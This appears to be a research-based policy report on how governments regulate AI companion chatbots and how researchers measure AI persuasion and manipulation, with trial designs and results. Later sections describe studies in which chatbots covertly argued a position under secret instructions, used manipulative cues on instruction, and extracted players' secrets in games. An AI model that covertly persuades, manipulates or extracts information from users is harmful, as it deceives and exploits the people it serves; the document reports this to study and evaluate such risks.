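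The provider does the assessment itself, and the provincial office reviews the reports in writing every year and checks the facts. If a provider has not done the assessment as the rules require, the office must order a new one, and it can inspect the company on site. The Measures do not require the office's approval before launch, but app stores must check that an app's assessment and filings are in order and act against apps that break the rules. The fines are small, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which is a greater threat to a large company than the fines.

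Companion products may also face an ethics review under separate rules. Duan and colleagues explain that these rules require outside experts to review certain AI projects, including human-machine systems that strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health. They think companion robots could fall directly into this group. However, experts can review a design without testing it on people.

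### How the final text differs from the draft

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published in December 2025 came closer to a mandated test of emotional reliance.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final text of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with named exclusions |
| User thresholds | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | The same |
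| Dependence | Providers must assess users' emotions and how dependent they are | Providers must warn users when they notice signs of excessive dependence |
| Risk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Emotional companionship only with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; other services need consent for under-14s |
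| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings, with no such ban |
| Assessment | Includes compliance with almost all the duties on providers | Eight subjects, none of them specifically dependence |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Under the draft, a provider would have had to estimate each user's dependence and report on how well it was doing so. Under the final text, providers are still expected to be able to warn of excessive dependence, which they can't do without some way of detecting it. But they must show a warning only when they notice the signs, so a provider that looks less carefully will have to show fewer warnings.

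There were reasons to soften the draft. Estimating users' dependence means analysing intimate conversations, and the draft itself made the duty to estimate it subject to users' privacy. Singer and Sheehan report that the scholar Jeremy Daum objected to having a human take over the conversation, because a stranger who suddenly appears in a chat the user thought was private could make a crisis worse.

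Chinese scholars have criticised the final version too. In *Precise Regulation of Human-Like AI Interaction Services and Its Realisation*, Dong and Wang (2026) want clearer definitions, a risk test at the outset, and attention to users' mental condition as well as their age when deciding who is vulnerable. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a governance researcher at Fudan University, argues that the principles still need to be turned into auditable design rules.

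The first large effect of the Measures was that companies shut down personas that users had built. ByteDance's Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen, which had about 166 million, did so around the July deadline. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. According to Just Security, all three companies left their general-purpose assistants unchanged. Some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners. Losing a companion at ten days' notice affects users too, yet the Measures require providers only to announce a closure, not to assess how it will affect people.

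### Crisis protocols in American states

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is the best-known American law on companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and guard against sexually explicit material. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to help, and regularly remind users that they are talking to a computer.

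A crisis protocol needs software that recognises a message such as "I don't want to be here tomorrow", a suitable reply and a helpline number. A tester can check the protocol by sending such messages and reading the replies. But a chatbot could refer every suicidal user to a helpline and still have made some of them more isolated. Measuring such effects would take following users over time and comparing them with a control group, which neither state requires operators to do.

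California's SB 243 does require one kind of measurement. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", meaning thoughts of suicide. From July 2027 they must also report their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. The law does not define "evidence-based", but a sensible reading is that operators need published or clinical evidence that their method identifies people who are having such thoughts. Clinicians have tools of this kind, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, whose questions move from a wish to be dead to thoughts of suicide, and then to a method, an intention and a plan.

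A chatbot usually has to infer this from ordinary conversation, where the presence of an alarming word is weak evidence. A word list would flag "This commute is killing me" but might miss a calm message about giving away a pet. To validate a detector, an operator could have clinicians rate a sample of conversations without seeing the detector's output, then compare the two. The comparison gives the detector's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and specificity (the share of other cases it doesn't flag).

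Even a good detector produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 150 of a service's 100,000 users express suicidal thoughts in a given week, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. It catches 135 of the 150, but also flags about 999 of the other 99,850:

share of alerts that are correct = 135 ÷ (135 + 999) ≈ 12 per cent

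A false alarm does little harm, since it only shows someone a helpline number they didn't need. But false alarms make California's future referral statistics hard to interpret. If an operator reports twice as many referrals as the year before, its users may be in greater distress, or it may have more users or a more sensitive detector. Readers also can't tell from the count whether the chatbot caused any of the distress.

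Oregon (SB 1546) and Washington (HB 2225) have also passed laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Just Security, they focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, with extra rules for minors against particular manipulative tactics. One such tactic is for the chatbot to act as if the user were abandoning it. Testers could look for this in transcripts, much as Google DeepMind's researchers counted manipulative cues. No American law has a general ban on encouraging dependence in adults. *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (Xin, 2026) attributes the difference from China to an American assumption that users should decide for themselves how close to get to a chatbot, and that the law should step in only in extreme cases.

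American enforcement also comes later. Singer and Sheehan contrast China's administrative supervision with California's reliance on transparency and on users' right to sue for damages. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to look for harm before its customers do, but it may also discourage the company from running a study whose results a court could later read.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children. The orders did not require the companies to run new tests, and nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

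### Proposals to protect children

Proposals for children involve either restricting access or checking the product. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley and others introduced in October 2025, would restrict access by barring minors from AI companions and requiring companies to verify users' ages. Such a ban requires testing the age checks, but it makes research on how companions affect children less pressing because children would not be allowed to use them.

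In January 2026 OpenAI and the campaign group Common Sense Media took the other approach in a joint proposal for a California ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It called for independent audits of the risks that AI products pose to children, with reports to the state's attorney general. An outside auditor would improve on China's system, in which providers assess themselves. But an auditor who saw only filters and parental controls could check only whether those worked. To find out whether children were becoming emotionally reliant on a chatbot and withdrawing from their friends, the auditor would need usage records or a study of families.

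### When a chatbot is a medical device

American law requires much stronger evidence when a chatbot is a medical device. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this intent largely from labels and advertising. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression would normally qualify. One marketed as a way to relax after work can usually avoid regulation as a device because it is considered a low-risk wellness product, even if many of its users are depressed.

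The evidence the FDA asks for depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market. For computerised behavioural therapy, its rules require clinical data that validate the therapy as the device delivers it, along with software testing and a hazard analysis. Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression that the FDA cleared in 2024, gives an idea of the standard, although it is not a conversational chatbot. Its maker compared the app with a sham version in a trial of 386 adults who were already taking antidepressants. The sham matters because people may feel better simply from having something to do every day.

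A chatbot that generates its replies is harder to validate than one with scripted replies, since patients in the trial and patients a year later will not see the same words. When an FDA advisory committee discussed such products in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any mental-health device based on generative AI. A trial that measures only symptoms could also miss reliance, because patients might score better on a depression scale after eight weeks but find it harder to do without the chatbot.

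This system gives companies an incentive not to claim health benefits. A company that claims one has to prove it in a trial, while a competitor can describe a very similar chatbot as a friend without running one.

### A general-purpose assistant used for comfort

Suppose a 45-year-old accountant checks spreadsheets with a general-purpose assistant that its maker advertises for office work. After her divorce, she begins telling it about her evenings. It answers warmly and remembers what she said the day before. Within four months, she is talking to it every night and has stopped seeing two close friends, but she never mentions suicide.

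In China, the maker would probably treat the product as a work assistant, as the largest companies did with theirs in July. A regulator could reply that her use has become continuing emotional interaction, but according to Just Security, the Measures offer no clear way to classify a product that is both tool and companion. New York's definition of an AI companion includes asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, but her assistant only answers what she writes. The law also exempts systems that companies design and market primarily for efficiency.

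California's definition is wider. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and it exempts productivity tools only if they are used for nothing else. Her assistant might therefore count as a companion chatbot. Its maker would then need a suicide protocol, but her conversations would never trigger it, and the break reminders are only for minors. The FDA would have no obvious reason to step in, because nobody has advertised the assistant as a treatment. The maker could follow all these rules without learning that she had stopped seeing her friends.

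## How is persuasion measured, and how strong is it?

Researchers usually measure persuasion with randomised trials in which some people talk to a model instructed to change their minds and others do not. In two large sets of trials, one conversation of around ten minutes moved people's stated views on British policy questions by about 9 to 13 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Most of that shift faded within months, and the effect was far smaller in a separate trial where a chatbot had to slip its arguments into everyday use. All of this research was voluntary, and staff of the AI Security Institute did some of it.

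### A persuasion trial, step by step

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials with adults in the UK, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The procedure is typical of the field.

The researchers first chose issues on which support could still rise, since a model can't do much to raise support for a policy that nearly everyone already backs. For the first round of conversations, they took ten policy statements from YouGov polls, all with middling support and balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. They later added about 700 more so that the results would not depend on a few topics.

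Each participant then received one issue at random and rated their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the three ratings to reduce the effect of a misread sentence or a slip of the slider. Participants also wrote a few lines explaining their view.

A computer randomly assigned each person to a persuasion group or a control group, which makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as stubbornness. To compare many versions of a persuader in the same trials, the researchers also randomised which model people talked to, which strategy it used and whether it had any information about them.

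People in the persuasion group chatted with the model for 2 to 10 exchanges. They could leave after two without losing pay, yet the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The control group had no persuasive conversation. In some other trials, the control group chats with a model about something neutral, so that only the persuasion differs. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from a model, much as Google DeepMind's control group read cards. A conversation with GPT-4o moved views only 2.9 points more than reading its message did.

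Everyone then rated the same three statements again. Between 2 and 4 per cent of participants dropped out after assignment, which can bias results if, say, people who found the model irritating were more likely to leave. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main findings held.

Finally, they asked some participants again a month later. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift produced by GPT-4o was still there.

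### How many people a trial needs

Every participant has two possible final scores, one if the model tries to persuade them and one if it doesn't. The difference is the effect on that person, but researchers can never observe both scores for the same person. They can estimate the average treatment effect, which is the average of these differences over all participants:

average treatment effect = (average final score in the persuasion group) − (average final score in the control group)

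If the persuasion group ends with an average of 61 and the control group with 50, the estimated effect is 11 points. That average doesn't show how the effect is spread across people. Everyone may have moved by 11 points, or one person in five may have moved by 55 while the rest didn't move.

Chance alone will produce some difference between two groups, so a trial needs enough people for a real effect to stand out. A standard formula gives the number:

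n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and δ is the smallest effect the researchers want to be able to detect. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no effect. The value 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size δ if there is one. With a standard deviation of 25 points:

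- for a 10-point effect, n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 100 = 98 people per group
- for a 2-point effect, n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450 people per group

An effect one-fifth as large needs 25 times as many people, because the formula squares δ.

Researchers can need fewer participants if they adjust for each person's starting score. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the required number falls to (1 − r²) times the original. With a correlation of 0.8, the 2-point trial would need about 880 people per group instead of 2,450.

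A few hundred people are enough to test whether a new model can persuade at all, but testing whether it is slightly more persuasive than the previous version can take thousands. A government that wanted such comparisons before every release would need a large, steady supply of volunteers.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The three British trials had 76,977 participants in total and tested 19 models on 707 issues. That allowed Hackenburg and colleagues to measure fairly small differences between models and methods.

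Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than one might expect. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. This pattern was clear among models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way, but there was no reliable link with size among models that companies had fine-tuned by their own methods.

Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, made more difference than computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had different post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The researchers estimated that training a model with 100 times the computing power would add only 3.2 points.

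The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising one. This made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive. It raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations brought no detectable gain.

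Training the small Llama model took less than a tenth of the computing power at which EU law presumes systemic risk, so rules that use size to decide which models developers must test could miss a persuasive one.

The researchers also compared eight instructions to the model, including a plain one to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the plain instruction. Some techniques that psychologists and campaigners favour did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own views before offering arguments.

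Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. This goes against a common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring arguments to their personal data. But the models were given only a person's starting view, their reasons for it and, in some versions, a few facts such as age and political party. A chatbot that remembers a year of private conversations has much more information about its user.

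The researchers used a model with web search to check the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

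Falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think it more likely that errors arise as a model makes more claims. Either way, testers who care about accuracy have to check the conversations as well as the persuasion scores.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

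*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

Skilled people are a harder comparison for AI than advertisements because they can respond to what someone says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) connected participants by text to either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The best performers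 among the skilled groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 21 days' notice, about 8 paid hours of research and the choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
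| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward, the debaters made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

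The AI's normal replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's lead therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver, not from understanding people better.

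The set-up probably made that advantage larger than it would be elsewhere. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or begin typing while the other person was writing. They were also strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better. The result means that a product that limits a model to short replies may be much less persuasive than the same model without a length limit.

Participants were bad at noticing errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

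Most of these results concern stated views, which people can change without giving anything up. To test behaviour, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The money was real, but giving a few pence from a bonus is very different from voting or making a large regular donation. Evidence on views can't show how AI would affect those decisions, because earlier work the researchers cite found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated.

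In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who had discussed policy and answered again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new choice about donating. The AI's remaining 1.9 points, though small, are some evidence that participants had not just told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since people have little reason to keep doing that ten months later.

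### Can a conversation change a belief that people care about?

Many participants in the policy trials probably had no strong feelings about their issue, and views that matter more to people may be harder to shift. In American trials by Hause Lin and colleagues, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

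AI conversations have substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even though believers often distrust official sources and can treat contrary evidence as part of the plot. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report two new experiments with 2,193 American adults, using a method they introduced in 2024. Participants describe a conspiracy theory they find convincing and the evidence they see for it. A model summarizes this in one statement, and participants rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then argues against the theory, responding to each participant's reasons, and participants rate the statement again.

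The experiments needed a control group because they kept only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or above, and some of them would have given a lower rating the second time anyway, since ratings fluctuate (regression to the mean). In the second experiment, the control group talked to a model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs, and their belief fell by 1.4 points. Among people who discussed their conspiracy theory, it fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. About 23 per cent of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group.

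In the first experiment the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what made it work.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants hear that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
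| The AI must persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The other differences could be due to chance, but most of these groups had only about 130 people, so the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. If a warning had cut the effect by a quarter, the experiment could easily have missed the reduction.

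Even among people in the first experiment who called their theory very or extremely important to how they saw the world, the versions that used evidence reduced belief by 8 points on average. In the second experiment, a single tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points, nearly as much as a full conversation.

Both new experiments measured belief immediately after the conversation. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which reports the same researchers' 2024 trials, found the effect undiminished two months later. In the policy trials, more than half of the effect had gone after a month. One possible reason for the difference is that a believer who learns that a key piece of evidence is false can't easily forget it, whereas an opinion on a tax or housing policy depends on many considerations that come to mind at some times and not others.

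AI models can increase false beliefs as well as reduce them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Costello and others in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all these trials, researchers paid people to sit through a conversation about a topic they had not chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and an app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then assigned 3,160 of them at random to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

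- One group used the ordinary chatbot.
- Another used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The remaining group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

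Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. To illustrate these effects, the researchers treated one survey question, on a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a vote. Covert argument moved a net 1 per cent of people to the chatbot's side, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation moved a net 21 per cent.

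Those 21 percentage points measure how many people switched between supporting and not supporting the policy, while the 13 points in the British trials are an average movement along a scale, so the two figures are not comparable. On the trial's own five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points. That equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, very close to the British result. The open conversation was therefore about as strong as usual, and the covert version was unusually weak.

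The covert argument rarely reached people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it connects with everyday talk about jobs and money. Other political subjects come up less often. Elections and voting accounted for about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

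Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of getting at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share estimates the effect on the people it actually reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A participant in the covert group might ask for help with a household budget and get a reply that included a sentence or two about basic income. The passages that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. The covert chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and the software deleted some mentions that looked forced. In the open group, the chatbot stayed on the subject and answered the person's objections.

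The timing of the survey also favoured the open conversation, because participants in that group rated their views immediately afterwards, while some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. The effect in the covert group was larger among people whose conversations had offered a chance to raise the subject within a day of the survey, though still well below that of the open conversation. That comparison is only suggestive, since those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

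Secrecy probably doesn't explain why the covert argument was weak. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people about the AI's aim made no detectable difference. In a side test, the American researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those of people who had a balanced conversation, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. Similar covert instructions thus had a clearer effect when people were discussing the subject.

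People in the covert group were slightly more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and as trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing customers, and that outside auditors could detect this by checking the chatbot's replies.

The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas the British trials showed that further training can make a model more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. In other ways, persuasion was easier than it would normally be, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and few Americans have firm views on basic income.

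A shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close election if it were real and reached enough voters. Whether an effect should count as dangerous will depend on its reach as well as its strength. Velez and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. The companies' usage records could provide that figure, which a one-session trial can't measure.

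## How is manipulation told apart from persuasion and tested?

A persuasion trial measures how far people's views moved, but not whether the model moved them fairly. Two people can end up at the same point on an opinion scale, one because the model gave them good evidence and the other because it frightened them. Testers need a definition of manipulation to call the second case manipulative. Some definitions depend on the method, others on the harm that follows or the number of people affected.

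### Three definitions, one patient

Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a supplement seller's chatbot for advice. It tells her, falsely, that the tablets are destroying her kidneys and that she has only days to act. She stops taking them, which raises her risk of a stroke.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act would probably make this unlawful. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a vulnerability such as age, disability or poverty. The ban applies only if the system also distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If the same scare had only led the woman to buy a harmless vitamin as well, the ban probably wouldn't apply. Article 5 is binding, but it does not itself require anyone to run a test.

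The EU Code of Practice calls on its signatories to test for strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, but only on a large scale or among high-stakes decision-makers. Frightening one patient off their medicine would be too small in scale, but a model that could do this to a million patients might qualify. The Code lists persuasion as a possible means, so a campaign that made only true statements might also count if it was selective enough to leave the public with a distorted picture.

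Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation by its method, which deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, while rational persuasion respects that ability. They say every attempt at manipulation causes "process harm" because it fails to respect the person's right to think for themselves, but "outcome harm" occurs only if the person changes a belief or action in a way that harms them.

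| What happens | Article 5 | Code of Practice | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives sound evidence and the woman changes treatment | Not banned | Not covered | Rational persuasion |
| It frightens her with a falsehood and she stops her tablets | Probably banned | Not covered | Manipulation |
| It frightens her and she buys a harmless vitamin | Probably not banned | Not covered | Manipulation |
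| It frightens her and she ignores it | Possibly banned, since likely harm is enough | Not covered | Manipulation |
| It frightens a million patients off their medicine | Probably banned | Probably covered | Manipulation |

Google describes harmful manipulation differently in the study and in its announcement of the study. The announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes it as tricking people into harmful choices. A chatbot that used invented statistics to terrify a smoker into quitting would meet the study's description but not the announcement's, because quitting is not a harmful choice.

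A definition based on method suits tests before release, because testers can read a model's messages long before they can observe any harm. But it is hard to decide which methods are unfair. A doctor's warning that untreated high blood pressure can kill is frightening but true. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates a real danger or invents one, so whoever scores the conversation has to know the facts.

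### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Google DeepMind published its study, which was voluntary company research, in March 2026. The researchers recruited 10,101 people through online work platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They ran nine experiments, with one on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each country.

The researchers split the participants in each experiment about equally among the one-sided cards, the AI with only a hidden goal, and the AI that also had instructions to manipulate.

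Participants in the finance experiments thought they were trying out an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between two fictional funds, one stable and one risky, and did so again after the conversation or the cards. They could then ask to see a professional adviser about using the strategy with their own money. They could also stake a bonus of about $1 on the strategy, believing that a replay of past market data might double or halve the stake.

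The health experiments used two invented sleep supplements. One worked within 20 minutes but left 30 per cent of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower but had few side effects. Participants could request a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers used two yes-or-no measures of belief change. People who began on the opposite side from the model "flipped" if they crossed the middle of the 0-to-100 scale. People who began neutral or on the model's side "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. These measures are easy to read but lose information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a move from 10 to 45 doesn't.

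| Outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio (AI told to manipulate against cards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Policy: willing to sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 |
| Policy: willing to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Finance: choice strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
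| Finance: choice flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

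The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference. In the finance experiments, 316 people strengthened their choice after talking to the AI told to manipulate and 328 did not, while among card readers 99 did and 489 did not:

odds ratio = (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) ≈ 4.76

The share of people who strengthened their choice rose from 17 to 49 per cent, which is slightly less than three times as many, not 4.76 times.

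The AI told to manipulate clearly did better than the cards on seven of the twelve outcomes. Its lead could be due to chance on donations, on requests for an adviser in finance, and on every health outcome except flips. Beliefs changed more easily than behaviour, even though the behaviour required very little of participants.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that AI manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. They measured the effect of a conversation relative to a set of cards, which explains part of the difference. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were persuasive by themselves, while the finance cards, presented as analysts' opinions, strengthened few people's choices. After talking to the AI told to manipulate, more people strengthened their view in health (59 per cent) than in finance (49 per cent). Different cards might therefore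 have changed the ranking.

The model also seems to have performed worse on health. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there, possibly because its built-in health safeguards made it stick closely to its instructions. When given only a hidden goal, it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did.

People in India differed from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, for instance, people in India were more willing to commit themselves or pay, although fewer of them strengthened their views. These figures combine all three groups in each country, including the card readers, so they show that people in India responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but not whether AI manipulation works better or worse there. The funds on offer were also different.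 The results are still a good reason not to assume that a UK finding applies in India.

### More manipulation did not mean more success

In the policy experiments, the researchers also counted how often the model used manipulative cues. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions, both of which argued for one side, did not clearly differ in their effect on any of the four policy outcomes. This fits with the British finding that much of the persuasive effect comes from facts and evidence.

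People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change them where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information, such as the news media. No cue was clearly linked to behaviour. These are correlations, and a model might well appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting.

Manipulation may still work. In finance, the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's choices than the version with only a hidden goal, and in health it did better on both measures of belief. The researchers did not count cues in those experiments, so it is unclear whether cues caused the difference.

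The counts are also uncertain, because a language model did the counting. It was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but only 57 per cent accurate on difficult cases labelled by non-experts. The gap between 30 and 9 per cent is probably too wide for these errors to explain, but the findings about single cues are less certain.

The result means a transcript can be good evidence of process harm but poor evidence of outcome harm. A developer that assessed manipulation from transcripts alone, as the EU Code appears to allow, would have rated these two versions far apart on policy, although they influenced people about equally. Training a model to avoid guilt and false alarms would make it treat users more fairly, but it might still change as many people's minds. Google DeepMind uses the same kind of trial to check its models against a manipulation threshold in its safety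 rules.

### Getting people to give away a secret

The AI Security Institute has tested deception by having people play games against AI. According to Gausen, AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secret information in games with about 16,000 participants, who had an incentive to withhold it if their partner was an AI. This was voluntary government research, not a test that a model had to pass.

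The secret was probably the player's gender, as in the guessing game in the AI Security Institute's research agenda. The institute intends that game partly as a safe way to measure how well AI can manipulate people into giving up personal information. Gender suits this aim, but most people would freely tell a stranger their gender, unlike their bank password. If there are only two possible answers, a detective who guesses at random will also be right about half the time.

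"Superhuman" presumably means that the AI got the secret more often than human players in the same role. Gausen gives no success rate for either, so the size of the lead is unknown. Beating those players also doesn't mean the AI would beat a professional interrogator or an experienced fraudster.

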